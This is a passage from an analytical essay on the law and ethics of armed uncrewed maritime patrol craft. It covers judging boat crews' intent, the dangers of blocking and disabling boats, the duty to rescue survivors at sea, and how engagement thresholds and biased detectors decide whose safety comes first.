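Following the boat also requires no judgement of intent, but the law limits it. Under UNCLOS, a coastal state's authorised ships may chase a foreign vessel onto the high seas for breaking the state's laws, but they must first give a signal that the vessel can see or hear, and they must not interrupt the chase. Guinea met neither condition. A private guard boat has no such right. It is unsettled whether a government craft's chase counts as uninterrupted if the craft keeps following after its operator has lost contact with it.

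At this stage a crewed patrol boat would often put an officer aboard to ask questions. A witness from the Royal Navy's side told a committee of the UK Parliament that the Navy's operations use the right to board and inspect foreign ships "all the time". An uncrewed craft has no one to send aboard. *The application of unmanned vehicle systems* (2025), a review of uncrewed craft in maritime law enforcement, describes a hull-climbing robot that helps boarding teams, but reports that such robots are still less common than other uncrewed systems. An uncrewed craft therefore can't take one of the most useful steps between following a boat and stopping it by force. Its owner can keep a crewed boat within reach to do the boarding, but this reduces the savings.

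To block the boat, the craft must predict how the person steering will react. To disable it, the craft must judge that the people aboard threaten someone's life and that nothing milder will stop them. Only the second judgement is directly about intent, and it comes when the least time is left. Suppose the boat is doing 40 knots and is two kilometres from the platform when the craft first hails it. If the craft spends 20 seconds each on hailing, signalling and blocking, the boat is then about 765 metres and 37 seconds away. If a sensor detects the boat at ten kilometres, the craft has about eight minutes for the same steps. An owner who could have afforded a longer-range sensor can't fairly blame a lack of time for skipping the warnings.

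### Four crews that behave alike

Four quite different groups could be in that boat, and for the first few minutes the craft's sensors might record much the same thing:

| Who is aboard | Why nobody answers | What they may do if blocked | What might reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishermen | No working radio, or too much engine noise | Turn away once they understand | Nets and gear; stopping when lit up |
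| Migrants | Fear of being sent back, or nobody knows the signals | Stand up and crowd to one side | More people than the boat can safely carry |
| Protesters | Silence is part of the plan | Try to get round the craft | Banners, cameras, a public announcement |
| Saboteurs | Silence is part of the plan | Try to get round the craft, or ram it | Possibly nothing until they act |

Saboteurs can fake these signs by carrying nets or unrolling a banner. Petrig (2021), in *Autonomous offender ships and international maritime security law*, describes the explosive boats that Houthi forces have steered by remote control at ships in the Red Sea since 2017. Most were converted pleasure boats, and their civilian appearance helped make them hard to detect.

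Protesters raise another difficulty because they do intend to enter the forbidden zone. In 2013, Greenpeace activists in inflatable boats tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Software designed to detect deliberate approaches to the platform would have correctly flagged their boats, but this would not have shown whether anyone was in danger. The intention that could justify serious force is the intention to kill or injure, and a boat's course is weak evidence of it because a protester and a bomber can follow the same route.

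It can be hard to tell even whether a ship is obeying an order. Equatorial Guinea claimed that the master of the tanker Heroic Idun had considered fleeing, because its navy had to tell him three times to stop his engines. The Marshall Islands, where the ship was registered, produced a video showing it slowing from 8.9 knots to 8.8. Both accounts could be true, because a ship that size takes a long time to lose speed. A tracker might easily miss a tenth of a knot and report that the ship had ignored the order.

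The same case shows how a patrol vessel can cause behaviour that then looks suspicious. Four days earlier, a Nigerian naval ship with its AIS switched off had approached the tanker in the evening. According to the Marshall Islands, the crew feared it was a pirate ship posing as a naval one, and the master moved further offshore as quickly as he could. Equatorial Guinea argued that the crew knew who was calling because the oil terminal had told them. An armed boat with nobody visible on board is likely to frighten people at least as much, so fleeing from it is poor evidence of guilt. The owner can reduce the problem by lighting and marking the craft clearly, and by telling local fishermen what it looks like and what its signals mean.

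People misread intentions too. In February 2012, two Italian marines guarding the tanker Enrica Lexie off India mistook a fishing boat for pirates and shot dead two fishermen. This is a point in favour of uncrewed craft, since one could have approached the fishing boat for a close look while the tanker sailed on, but it could have done that equally well under remote control.

### Intent that investigators could not settle

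Intent is harder to judge when a ship damages a cable than when it damages a platform, because ships sometimes break cables by accidentally dragging their anchors. On 17 and 18 November 2024, two data cables in the Baltic Sea failed, and suspicion fell on a Chinese bulk carrier, Yi Peng 3, that had passed over both. The ship lay at anchor between Denmark and Sweden for about a month while naval vessels and coast guards watched it. Swedish accident investigators eventually went aboard during a visit led by Chinese officials. In April 2025, they reported that they couldn't determine whether somebody had released the anchor on purpose or the crew had failed to secure it.

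Another bulk carrier, the Vezhen, damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia on 26 January 2025. Swedish authorities seized the ship on suspicion of sabotage. Eight days later, the prosecutor announced that the damage was not sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. If a craft guarding the cable had used force on the basis of the ship's track, it would have attacked the crew for an accident.

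In both cases, investigators could examine the anchor and question the crew. A patrol craft can't do either, and would have had only the ship's position, speed and perhaps a picture of its anchor chain. A confident judgement of intent based on the ship's movements alone would have gone beyond what the investigators could establish with far better evidence. Two incidents are too few to show how often anchors break cables by accident.

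Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) work on this problem for ports and wind farms. DLR's *Keeping watch* says that a ship following a wind farm's power cable is conspicuous, especially where the cable lies close to the seabed's surface. But the ship may have defective steering, and its AIS may be silent because of a technical fault. The article suggests contacting the vessel, since the difference between a hazard and a harmless event often "comes down to nuance".

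DLR tested its monitoring system in a German harbour in October 2022. One team played intruders, with some setting off a smoke grenade on land as a distraction while others approached by inflatable boat. The system combined the sensor data and alerted a second team, who turned the boat away. The system detected the intrusion, but the test showed little about judging intent because everyone in the boat was playing an intruder. Including some boats with harmless occupants, such as lost anglers, would have tested that better.

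A craft guarding a cable can often respond well without knowing whether a ship is threatening the cable on purpose. It can send the message "Your anchor is dragging, raise it" in either case. A careless crew will probably obey, and saboteurs will know that someone is recording them. The craft can then follow the ship and report it, so that a crewed vessel or the next port can investigate. If the ship carries on, the cable may break, and the owner will have to accept that. Repairs can take weeks and cost millions, but a break doesn't usually kill anyone, so protecting a cable can't by itself justify shooting at a crew. Force might be justified if the cable were a hospital's only source of power, but a backup generator would still be a better solution.

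### How blocking and disabling can kill

Restraint is easier to recommend when there are options between verbal warnings and gunfire. Manufacturers and navies often call these options non-lethal, but at sea they may kill even when the user does not intend it.

In March 1997, the Italian navy corvette Sibilla tried to turn back the Kateri i Radës, an overcrowded boat carrying Albanians across the Adriatic. Nobody fired a weapon, but the ships collided, the boat sank and about 80 people died. Even a small craft can carry a lot of energy. A 30-tonne patrol boat at 25 knots carries about 2.5 megajoules, as much as a 1.5-tonne car at just over 200 kilometres an hour. At 5 knots it carries a twenty-fifth as much, because energy depends on the square of speed. A craft that gets into position early and blocks slowly is therefore much less dangerous than one that cuts across at full speed. But a slow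 block works only if the craft detects the other boat in time, and passengers crowding to one side can still capsize their own boat without any contact.

Disabling a boat's engine can also kill people. The US Coast Guard uses marksmen in helicopters to shoot out the outboard motors of suspected smuggling boats after warning shots. The marksman can see where people are sitting and wait for someone to move away from the motor. An autonomous patrol craft would need software that could track each person in a bouncing boat at night and predict where a bullet might go after hitting metal. Fouling the propeller with a rope or net avoids the danger of gunfire, but either method leaves a small boat without power. The boat can then turn side-on to the waves and fill with water. If it is carrying migrants and already overloaded, everyone on board could drown.

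Even the laser dazzler on Singapore's patrol boats could lead to deaths, since a person steering at 40 knots who suddenly can't see may hit the platform or throw a passenger overboard. The craft should therefore treat every such measure as potentially lethal and assess the danger people will face from the sea afterwards. Stopping an engine may be a mild measure in calm, warm water with a crewed boat nearby, but at night in a winter storm it may be little better than firing at the boat.

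### When someone attacks the empty craft

Suppose the unlit boat ignores the platform and rams the patrol craft. A guard on board could use force to defend his own life, but there is no guard, so the remaining grounds for force are protecting property and other people.

Protecting property is a weak justification for force that could kill. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, a non-binding code for police from 1990, allow officers to use firearms against people essentially only to prevent death or serious injury. National laws vary in how much force they let people use to defend property, but it is hard to see how the value of a boat could justify killing the four people attacking it. Political leaders sometimes reason the same way. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he called off a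 retaliatory strike after hearing that it would probably kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

The best counter-argument is that the craft may defend itself for the workers' sake, because an attack on it is the first stage of an attack on them. Attackers who want to reach the platform might start by sinking the craft, and if it must let them, the workers lose their protection just when they need it.

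Two years after the bombing of the USS Cole, attackers used another boat packed with explosives against the French tanker Limburg off Yemen (Islam, 2024, *Maritime Security in a Technological Era*). With remote control, attackers don't have to risk their own lives. They could send one boat to destroy the guard and a second towards the people it was guarding.

But under this argument the craft may use force to defend the workers, and defending itself only sometimes protects them. If smugglers ram it ten kilometres from the platform and then head out to sea, they have destroyed some equipment and threatened nobody. If they ram it 600 metres from the platform and then turn towards the workers, the threat may be serious and immediate. Ramming the craft is also evidence of intent, but it isn't conclusive, because protesters might ram it to get past and a frightened fisherman might hit it by accident.

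How much losing a craft matters also depends on what else protects the workers it guards. If they can reach a shelter, or a second craft is nearby, losing the first may not put them in much danger. If they depend on a single craft, its survival matters much more, but that is because the owner chose to rely on one. An owner shouldn't gain more freedom to kill strangers by spending less on protecting its own staff. The workers shouldn't have to die because the owner saved money either, so the craft may still have to use force to save them. The owner would then share the blame for leaving no better option.

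Force is easier to justify against Petrig's remote-controlled boats. If the attacking boat is empty, sinking it can't kill anyone aboard, so the craft can act on much weaker evidence, provided the explosion won't hurt people nearby. Petrig notes that there is also nobody aboard to arrest. Whether the boat is empty may therefore be the most important thing for the craft to find out, and a thermal camera can help with that far more than with judging intent. The camera can still miss people under a tarpaulin or below deck, so an apparently empty boat should get the same warnings as any other while time allows.

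An unarmed craft that is being seized can sound its alarm, transmit its last pictures and try to get away. An armed craft must also keep the attackers from getting a working gun. Its designers can include a mechanism that locks or destroys the firing system when somebody seizes the boat, which should not explode while people are on deck.

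## The duty to rescue people in the water

Ramming, blocking and gunfire can all put people in the water, and anyone near enough has a duty to help them. In peacetime, this duty comes mainly from two treaties. Article 98 of UNCLOS says states must require the masters of their ships to assist anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea, to go to people in distress when they hear of them, and to help the other vessel after a collision. A master is excused if helping would seriously endanger the ship, crew or passengers. SOLAS places a similar duty on masters directly. Völkerrechtsblog's *In Rescue of Rescuers Amidst Naval Warfare* points out that SOLAS only encourages warships and other government ships to comply, while Article 98 has no such exception. Article 98 therefore covers an uncrewed naval patrol boat if the boat counts as a ship and somebody counts as its master.

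In war, the main rule is Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention (ICRC, *Article 18*, 1949). After each engagement, the warring parties must "without delay, take all possible measures" to find and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick on both sides, and to search for the dead.

The words "after each engagement" in Article 18 matter to commanders because they mean a ship need not stop for survivors while enemy forces nearby can still attack it. On 22 September 1914, a German submarine torpedoed the British cruiser Aboukir in the North Sea, then sank two other cruisers that had stopped to pick up survivors. More than 1,400 men died.

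Opinio Juris' *The Sea Is Still Cruel* (2017) notes that, according to the ICRC's commentary on the convention, wilfully leaving shipwrecked survivors without help may amount to wilful killing, a grave breach of the convention. The article adds that nobody is sure when this applies, partly because the phrase "all possible measures" is so unclear. This uncertainty is hard on submarine commanders, who may have to decide quickly and without a lawyer.

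### Why people at sea owe each other rescue

In *Naval robots and rescue*, Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) give the fullest discussion of what this duty means for uncrewed craft. They start from the duty's role as social insurance, which makes everyone who sails safer, and point out that the burden is usually small because most ships seldom have to rescue anybody. Even in war, letting sailors drown after their ship has sunk does little to help win it.

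They add three other reasons. Families suffer badly when they have no body to bury or don't know whether a relative is dead. Abandoning people takes away their hope, which is a separate evil even if nobody would have reached them in time. And sailors are enemies only because they are combatants, so once they are in the water, ethically they are only people who need help.

The insurance argument is strongest when those who must provide rescue may one day need it themselves. Sparrow and colleagues worry that engineers who design uncrewed craft never expect to be adrift. A navy that sent only machines into battle would likewise have far fewer sailors to be rescued and less to gain from keeping the custom alive. It would still have troopships and merchant crews at sea, but the case for making its craft help would depend more on the other three reasons.

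### When all possible measures are none

Suppose an uncrewed craft sinks a frigate 300 kilometres from the nearest other vessel. A ship doing 20 knots would take about eight hours to arrive. People without protective clothing may survive for only one to three hours in water at 5°C. If the craft carries no raft, no measures are possible, so its navy can say that it took all possible measures.

Sparrow and colleagues regard replacing crewed ships with autonomous craft as a transfer of risk. The attacker's own sailors are safer because they stay at home, while enemy and neutral sailors lose the chance of rescue they would have had after an attack by a crewed ship. Survivors in the water threaten nobody, so military necessity can't justify making them bear that risk. This transfer also weakens the argument that autonomous weapons will spare non-combatants, since shipwrecked people are among those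 the law protects.

Defenders of uncrewed craft can reply that nobody expects a torpedo, mine or cruise missile to rescue anyone. Navies have used such weapons for generations, and Sparrow and colleagues know of little or no pressure on designers to add rescue equipment. If an armed craft is only a more sophisticated torpedo, there seems little reason for it to carry a raft. Defenders can also argue that the duty belongs to the warring parties, who are people and states, and that the craft is only a tool. A party that must search for survivors can use other means than the weapon that sank them.

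There is a practical objection too. Rescue equipment makes a craft larger, slower, more expensive and perhaps less reliable. Releasing a raft may reveal a submersible whose value depends on staying hidden. If the craft is then lost, sailors who were relying on its protection may die.

### What changes when a craft acts like a ship

One weakness of the comparison with torpedoes is that a torpedo destroys itself when it hits, while a craft that fires a torpedo or a gun remains afterwards, sometimes as the only vessel for hundreds of kilometres. Sparrow and colleagues also point out that until recently only crewed ships and aircraft could carry out a rescue, so nobody had reason to ask whether a weapon should. Navies now want uncrewed craft because these craft can do complicated things that ships do. It seems inconsistent to praise a craft for patrolling an ocean alone for two months but treat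 it as no more than a torpedo when someone nearby is drowning.

The usual excuse for not rescuing people, that stopping would endanger those on board, is weaker when the craft is empty. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that such a craft might have to help even during a battle. They expect governments to struggle to persuade other countries that a machine's "safety" matters more than human lives.

The excuse still gives an owner some protection when the ship is empty, because Article 98 mentions serious danger to the ship as well as to the people aboard. The drafters presumably listed the ship mainly because losing it would endanger everyone on it, but they didn't say so. In war, losing the craft may also expose friendly forces elsewhere. An owner who relies on this should be able to say whose lives depend on the craft, because its price isn't a sufficient reason.

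Sparrow and Lucas also argue that it is harder for a craft without rescue equipment to attack proportionately. In the earlier example, a torpedo has a 60 per cent chance of sinking a supply ship and killing 15 civilians, and otherwise kills two, so the expected number of deaths is 9.8. If five of the 15 die in the explosion and ten drown later, and rafts would save eight of those ten, the expected number falls to 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2, or 5. Carrying rafts might therefore make an otherwise excessive attack lawful. This gives navies a military reason to carry them, which may be more persuasive than an appeal to humanity.

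### Leaving the capacity out

If a craft has to help only when it is able to, the easiest way for a navy to avoid the duty is to build craft that can't rescue anyone. Sparrow and colleagues accept the principle behind this loophole, that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. They note that one could also say the duty remains but nobody can fulfil it, or that the navy has an excuse, though the people in the water drown whichever description is right.

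It is better to ask who made rescue impossible, and when. We blame a lifeguard who can't throw a swimmer a lifebelt because he left it at home. Under the tracing condition for meaningful human control, people are likewise responsible for an earlier choice that removed their later ones. Article 18 supports this approach because it binds each warring party as a whole, and the officials who write a craft's specification act for that party just as its captains do. Those officials also can't plead haste because, unlike a submarine commander in battle, they have years to decide and lawyers to consult.

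However, Article 18 takes effect after an engagement and doesn't tell states what equipment to buy in peacetime. The long use of mines and torpedoes suggests that states never thought it did. Sparrow and colleagues concede that this counts against reading a design duty directly into the treaty, and they find that reading persuasive mainly for larger craft that stay at sea for long periods. They propose a new moral duty, supported by the same reasons as the old one, for readers who reject that reading. Some lawyers also doubt that the existing rules are adequate. The International Maritime Rescue Federation reports that Petrig told a panel on rescue in war zones that the legal framework may be outdated.

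A moral duty to plan for rescue when designing a craft seems right, but it needs a limit, because every craft could carry one more raft. Before sending an armed craft anywhere, a state could reasonably be expected to explain how the survivors of an attack there would get help. A small boat operating beside a crewed frigate needs little rescue equipment, because the frigate can pick people up. A large underwater vehicle hunting alone needs rafts unless the state has a very good reason to leave them out. Criminal law probably can't enforce this duty, since an official who cuts rafts from a budget hasn't wilfully left any particular person to drown.

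### What each kind of craft could do

Sparrow and colleagues describe three levels of help: reporting where survivors are, dropping rafts or other flotation, and taking people aboard. Applied to the main kinds of craft, and with some simpler measures added, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Kind of craft | Help it could give | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo, mine or exploding boat | None after the attack | It destroys itself |
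| Aerial drone | Send pictures and a position | Nobody may be near enough to come |
| Small surface craft | Report, stand by with lights on, drop lifejackets or a small raft | Little space, and its propellers can injure swimmers |
| Large surface craft | Drop several rafts, and perhaps one day take people aboard | Medical care, and survivors who might seize or sabotage it |
| Small underwater vehicle | Release a beacon | Almost no space, and poor means of finding people |
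| Large underwater vehicle | Release rafts while submerged | It may reveal that it was there |

Reporting is the cheapest measure, but in the frigate example it would save few people, because help is eight hours away. A raft gets people out of the water and gives a distant ship time to arrive. An inflatable raft for ten people weighs around 100 kilograms in its container, about 0.3% of the weight of one of Singapore's 30-tonne patrol boats. An uncrewed craft also saves the space that bunks, a galley and its own lifeboats would take up. In 2015, the European research project ICARUS demonstrated uncrewed boats that could deliver a self-inflating raft, so the technology already exists.

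Finding people in the water is harder than dropping rafts for them. Sparrow and colleagues call detecting a single swimmer a formidable challenge, and think it more realistic to detect rafts and lifejackets that emit light or signals. But a craft that has just sunk a ship can release its rafts where the ship was, without detecting each swimmer.

Stealth is the best reason for an underwater vehicle not to help survivors, but designers can reduce the problem. Submarines can already leave behind devices that transmit only after the submarine has gone. A vehicle could release a distress beacon that works the same way, along with a raft for survivors to use while they wait. Some people might die in cold water during the delay, and the enemy would still learn that something had been there, though in many cases they will already know this from the sinking.

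Taking people aboard an uncrewed ship is much more ambitious. In 2017, Sparrow and colleagues suspected that it was beyond the technology of the time, partly because there would be no one to treat the wounded except other survivors. They expected the question to come up again once navies built uncrewed ships large enough to replace a corvette, a small warship.

### Cargo ships and navies

The rules for uncrewed merchant ships have progressed further than those for navies. In June 2025, according to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, the committee decided that ships without crews should be able to help people in distress and would need a plan for doing so. DNV, which certifies ships, adds that the code for these ships doesn't relax SOLAS, so an owner needs the flag state's agreement for any exemption.

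The code that IMO adopted the following year has a short chapter on search and rescue. Under the code, each ship and its remote operations centre should have a specific plan that lets the master help people in distress when obliged to. Rescue equipment should be safe to use with no crew present. Anyone the ship picks up should have a way to talk to the operations centre and safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety.

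This closes only part of the loophole. The chapter covers how "rescue equipment provided on board" should work, but not what equipment a ship should have, so an owner could write a plan that consists largely of calling the coastguard. Still, the chapter addresses the need for an empty ship to prepare for strangers in the water, which is the point designers of armed craft could most easily overlook.

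The code is voluntary and excludes warships. Oddly, this means an uncrewed freighter that has harmed nobody should have a rescue plan, but an armed craft that has just sunk a ship does not need one under the code. Navies could adopt the rescue chapter as policy without waiting for a treaty, and some have craft with room for rescue equipment. Australia has displayed supply caches for its uncrewed craft to deliver, and a vehicle that can deliver those could presumably deliver a raft.

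### Chasing or stopping

A craft that can help must also decide when to stop fighting or chasing. In war, it has to judge whether an engagement is over. A sea that looks empty is weak evidence that it is, as the crews of the British cruisers found in 1914, when the danger was under water. But an uncrewed craft can risk being wrong more often, because nobody aboard dies if a hidden submarine sinks it while it releases rafts. Designers could therefore set it to help earlier than a crewed ship would, unless friendly sailors depend on it at that moment.

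In peacetime, the duty to rescue applies at once, not only after an engagement ends. Suppose the patrol craft in the invented case blocks the unlit boat, and two of the four people fall overboard. If the other two flee out to sea, the craft should stop for those in the water. Catching a suspect is not worth a life, and radar or another vessel may be able to follow the boat. A smuggler who knows this could push a passenger overboard to escape. The craft should stop even then, since the passenger has done nothing to forfeit rescue, and the owner should accept that some smugglers will get away.

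The decision is harder if the boat carries on towards the platform. At 40 knots, it covers about 600 metres in half a minute, so a craft that stops even briefly may not catch it again. Article 98 gives little guidance, because its exception for serious danger covers the ship, crew and passengers but not workers on a nearby platform. Much of the conflict is removed if the craft can drop a raft without slowing down, continue the chase and come back. But a raft doesn't help someone who is unconscious or too cold to climb in. The craft can't pull that person out, so it may help most by staying alongside with its lights on until a crewed boat arrives, which leaves the platform unguarded.

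## How a design sets whose safety comes first

A patrol craft that stays beside someone in the water leaves the platform's workers less protected, and one that returns to the platform may let that person die. Its designers made that choice before it sailed, even if they thought they were only writing a list of tasks. Any rule about when the craft may fire also makes one group safer by putting another in more danger, because the craft can rarely be certain that a boat is hostile. If it fires on uncertain evidence, it will sometimes kill harmless people, and if it holds fire, it will sometimes let attackers through.

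Courts face a similar problem when they use software to predict which defendants will be rearrested. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, calls the thresholds for detention "value-laden" because whoever sets them is trading people wrongly detained against people harmed by those wrongly released. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) gives a military example, in which demanding less evidence catches more enemies but may mean shooting down one of your own pilots.

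### Deriving the threshold

Suppose there is a probability p that an approaching boat is hostile, and the craft can only fire or hold fire. To compare the two, we count the people each would harm and give each person a weight. Three totals matter:

- B is the weighted harm of attacking an innocent boat.
- C is the weighted harm of letting an attacker through.
- A is the weighted harm to attackers whom the craft stops.

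Holding fire at an innocent boat harms nobody. The expected harm of firing is therefore pA + (1 − p)B, and the expected harm of holding fire is pC. Firing does less expected harm when pA + (1 − p)B is smaller than pC, which rearranges to:

p > B/(B + C − A)

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold. Long derives the same result in a more general form from the values of all four outcomes. The formula applies only if C is greater than A. Otherwise, stopping the attackers does at least as much harm as their attack would, and firing never lowers the expected harm, however likely an attack is.

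### The four people in the boat

In the invented case, an unlit boat with four people in it approaches the platform. Assume that gunfire would kill all four and always stop an attack, and that an attack would kill ten workers on average. The threshold still depends on how much each person counts:

| Whose deaths count | Threshold | If p is 35% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people and workers equally, attackers not at all | 4/(4 + 10) = 29% | Fire | Fire |
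| Everyone equally, including attackers | 4/(4 + 10 − 4) = 40% | Hold | Fire |
| Innocent people in the boat three times as much as workers, attackers not at all | 12/(12 + 10) = 55% | Hold | Hold |

Every row uses the same sensor data. A better camera might move the estimate from 35 to 50 per cent, but the owner would still have to choose a row. None of the rows is absurd. An owner might choose the threefold weight, for example, because they share the common view that killing a bystander is worse than failing to save a worker.

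Counting the attackers' lives changes the threshold only if they would survive being let through. If they are suicide bombers, 14 people die when they are let through, rather than ten, and the threshold with everyone counted equally is 4/(4 + 14 − 4), or 29 per cent again.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how a threshold weighs one group's safety against another's. Suppose attackers count for nothing. The 90 per cent threshold set by the owner in the earlier example is then right only if each innocent person in the boat counts 22.5 times as much as a worker. A threshold of 10 per cent would mean that each worker counts 3.6 times as much as an innocent person in the boat. The owner may have picked 90 per cent because it sounded careful, or because he didn't trust the software's estimates. Distrust is a good reason for caution, but it would be better to correct the estimates,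 since the owner could then see how much protection the workers were losing.

Even the ten expected deaths depend partly on the owner's choices. If he builds a shelter that cuts them to four, the threshold for firing rises from 29 to 50 per cent when attackers' deaths are not counted. If their deaths are counted fully, C equals A, so the craft should never fire.

### How often an alarm is right

The probability in the formula must account for how rare attackers are, known as the base rate. Suppose a detector, like the warship-recognition software in the earlier example, flags 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other boats. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are again correct.

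That is well below every threshold in the table. Among 100,000 contacts, the detector would flag 99 attackers and 999 harmless boats. If the craft fired at every flagged boat, and each boat carried four people, it would kill 3,996 innocent people to save 990 workers.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, combines the base rate and the weights in one rule. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) explains that the best setting depends on how common the signal is and on the value of each outcome. The craft should fire only if its evidence is more than (1 − P)/P × B/(C − A) times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless boat, where P is the base rate. For the three rows of the table, that threshold is about 400, 666 and 1,200. An alarm from this detector is only 99 times as likely to come from an attacker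 as from a harmless boat. An alarm alone would justify firing only if attackers were much more common, at about one contact in 250 for the lowest threshold and one in 83 for the highest.

Attacks are so rare that nobody knows the real base rate at most platforms. Somebody still has to assume one, and engineers can do so by accident. Suppose they train the software on staged approaches, half of them by people playing attackers, and it calculates its scores as if half of all boats were hostile. The same alarm would then give a reading of 99 per cent instead of 9, and the craft would fire even with a threshold of 90 per cent.

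Engineers often have good reasons to change the proportions in their training data. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes training a ship detector on satellite scenes cut into tiles. The developers kept every tile that contained a vessel but only 30 per cent of the empty ones, so that empty background wouldn't dominate. This is sensible for finding ships, but anyone who wants to compare such a detector's scores with an engagement threshold must first adjust the scores to the proportions at sea.

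### Boats that the data leave out

An autonomous craft may detect some people's boats much less reliably than others', even if the weights in its design seem fair. Small boats reflect little radar energy, and echoes from the waves can hide them. According to *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (2022), critics have linked radar's poor detection of small targets to several accidents involving small boats.

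*xView3-SAR* (2022) reports a similar problem in a competition to find vessels, some of them fishing illegally, in satellite radar images. The models generally did better on larger vessels. Small ones seemed harder to find in the Adriatic than elsewhere, perhaps because more of them there are not made of metal. On a scale where 1 means no missed vessels and no false alarms, the winning model scored 0.77 overall but only 0.53 near the shore. These scores don't apply to a patrol craft's own radar, which works at much closer range, but a similar pattern there would make people who fish close to land in small wooden boats more likely to be missed.

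A craft's vision software depends on the images that engineers train it with. Most of the datasets for uncrewed surface craft covered by *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024) label a general category of ship or boat, and their more specific labels overlap little. Software trained on such labels may detect a boat without being able to tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) reports that methods entered in an obstacle detection competition performed differently on familiar things, such as people and boats, than on things found only at sea, such as mooring piers. The organisers suspected that the entrants had relied on general-purpose training images.

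More training images help only if they show the kinds of boats a craft will meet. *WUTDet* (2026) presents roughly 100,000 images, including scenes in fog, rain, glare and darkness, but all of them were filmed in visible light in the waters of Zhoushan, in eastern China. The dataset was built for navigation, where this narrow coverage may matter less. A guard craft off West Africa that relied on it would have had no training on the wooden canoes that local people fish from.

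Reifschneider's *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports the most relevant test for security. His system warns a port about hostile uncrewed boats by checking whether a vessel moves like the kind of vessel it appears to be. It wrongly flagged 37 of 757 harmless approaches, or 4.9 per cent. Pleasure boats accounted for 31 of these false alarms in 253 approaches, a rate of 12.3 per cent, compared with about 1.2 per cent for all other vessels. The overall rate therefore understates the risk of a false alarm for people in pleasure boats, even if it would reassure a port manager.

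The system flagged none of the 43 approaches by fishing boats. With so few cases, the rule of thumb used earlier for Singapore's trials suggests that the true flagging rate could still be about 7 per cent. Reifschneider also had too little data to set separate limits for fishing boats, so he used limits based on several kinds of vessel together.

A change to the system's alarm limits shifted false alarms from pleasure boats to ferries. One of the system's two checks measures how fast a vessel is closing on the site. When Reifschneider replaced that check's separate limits for each kind of vessel with a single limit, the false-alarm rate for pleasure boats fell from 10.4 to 8.8 per cent. But the check now flagged 12 of 151 ferry approaches, and its overall false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent. An engineer could easily make that change without realising that it favours yachtsmen over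 ferry passengers.

The harmless approaches came from one week of transponder signals off the United States, so the data leave out small boats without transponders. The unlit boat in the invented case probably has no transponder. The attacks were simulated. Reifschneider recommends the method for alerting people, not for stopping boats autonomously. That seems right, because a false alert may only lead to a few questions over the radio for a yachtsman, while a false alarm that fires a gun could kill him.

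Long argues that to judge whether a system treats groups fairly, we should ask whether a given score means the same probability of attack for every group, rather than whether false-alarm rates are equal. When a score means different probabilities, people who apply one threshold to everyone are in effect applying different ones. Unequal false-alarm rates don't by themselves prove unfairness, because if attackers prefer speedboats, even perfectly accurate scores will usually lead to more false alarms among harmless speedboats.

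Suppose 40 per cent of the fibreglass boats that a craft scores at 40 per cent are hostile, but only 20 per cent of the wooden boats with that score are. An owner who counts everyone equally, including attackers, sets the threshold for firing at 40 per cent. The craft will then fire at wooden boats that have only a 20 per cent chance of being hostile. An owner would deliberately choose that threshold only if an innocent person in a wooden boat counted three-eighths as much as anyone else, a weighting nobody would write into a specification.

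The craft could also make the opposite error and rate wooden boats as less dangerous than they are. Their crews would then be less likely to be shot, but attackers in wooden boats could more easily reach the workers. If the craft doesn't detect a boat at all, it may run the boat down, or leave without helping the people in the water.

### Defaults, boundaries and weapons

What a craft does by default when it loses its link can change whose safety comes first. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a driverless taxi that stopped on streetcar tracks in San Francisco and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. They conclude that stopping is not always the safest way to fail. If the patrol craft always holds fire when its link is down, it will do so even when an attack is 99 per cent likely. If harm to attackers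 is left out, holding fire at that probability minimises expected harm only if each innocent person in the boat counts as much as nearly 250 workers. The owner may have a better reason for the rule, since the software might put the probability at 99 per cent when it is really 9. Either way, the workers lose protection when the radio fails, though nothing about them or the boat has changed.

Patrol boundaries determine how many harmless people the craft meets. Reifschneider notes that a site in open water has few approaches, while one in a busy channel has frequent harmless ones. Suppose one attacker a year comes to the platform, along with 200 harmless boats that pass within 500 metres and 20,000 that pass within ten kilometres. With the same detector as before, about 33 per cent of alarms in the small zone are correct, and the craft wrongly flags two boats a year. In the large zone, about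 0.5 per cent of alarms are correct, and the craft wrongly flags 200 boats a year. The large zone gives the workers more warning but exposes fishermen to many more encounters with an armed craft.

The choice of equipment also affects who is at risk, because the formula compares only firing with holding fire. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors a more useful version, with two thresholds for the probability of a disease: a doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test in between. A patrol craft's test could be a searchlight or a closer look, if there is time for one.

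A less deadly weapon creates a similar middle band. Suppose the craft also carries a net that fouls propellers. The net stops half of all attackers, and when the craft uses it on a harmless boat, one of the four people aboard drowns on average. If harm to attackers counts for nothing, using the net causes less expected harm than doing nothing once p exceeds 17 per cent, and firing the gun causes less than using the net only once p exceeds 37.5 per cent. Without a net, firing causes less expected harm than doing nothing once p exceeds 29 per cent. An owner who leaves the net ashore to save money is therefore choosing to have the craft fire at boats that are between 29 and 37.5 per cent likely to be hostile, when it could have used the net.

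The crudest way to rank people is to leave some of them out. The list of risks at the start of the MASS Code's risk assessment chapter omits people on other vessels, so an owner who counted only those risks would set B at zero. The threshold would then also be zero, and with attackers also left out, the craft would fire at any boat with the slightest chance of being hostile.

### What the formula leaves out

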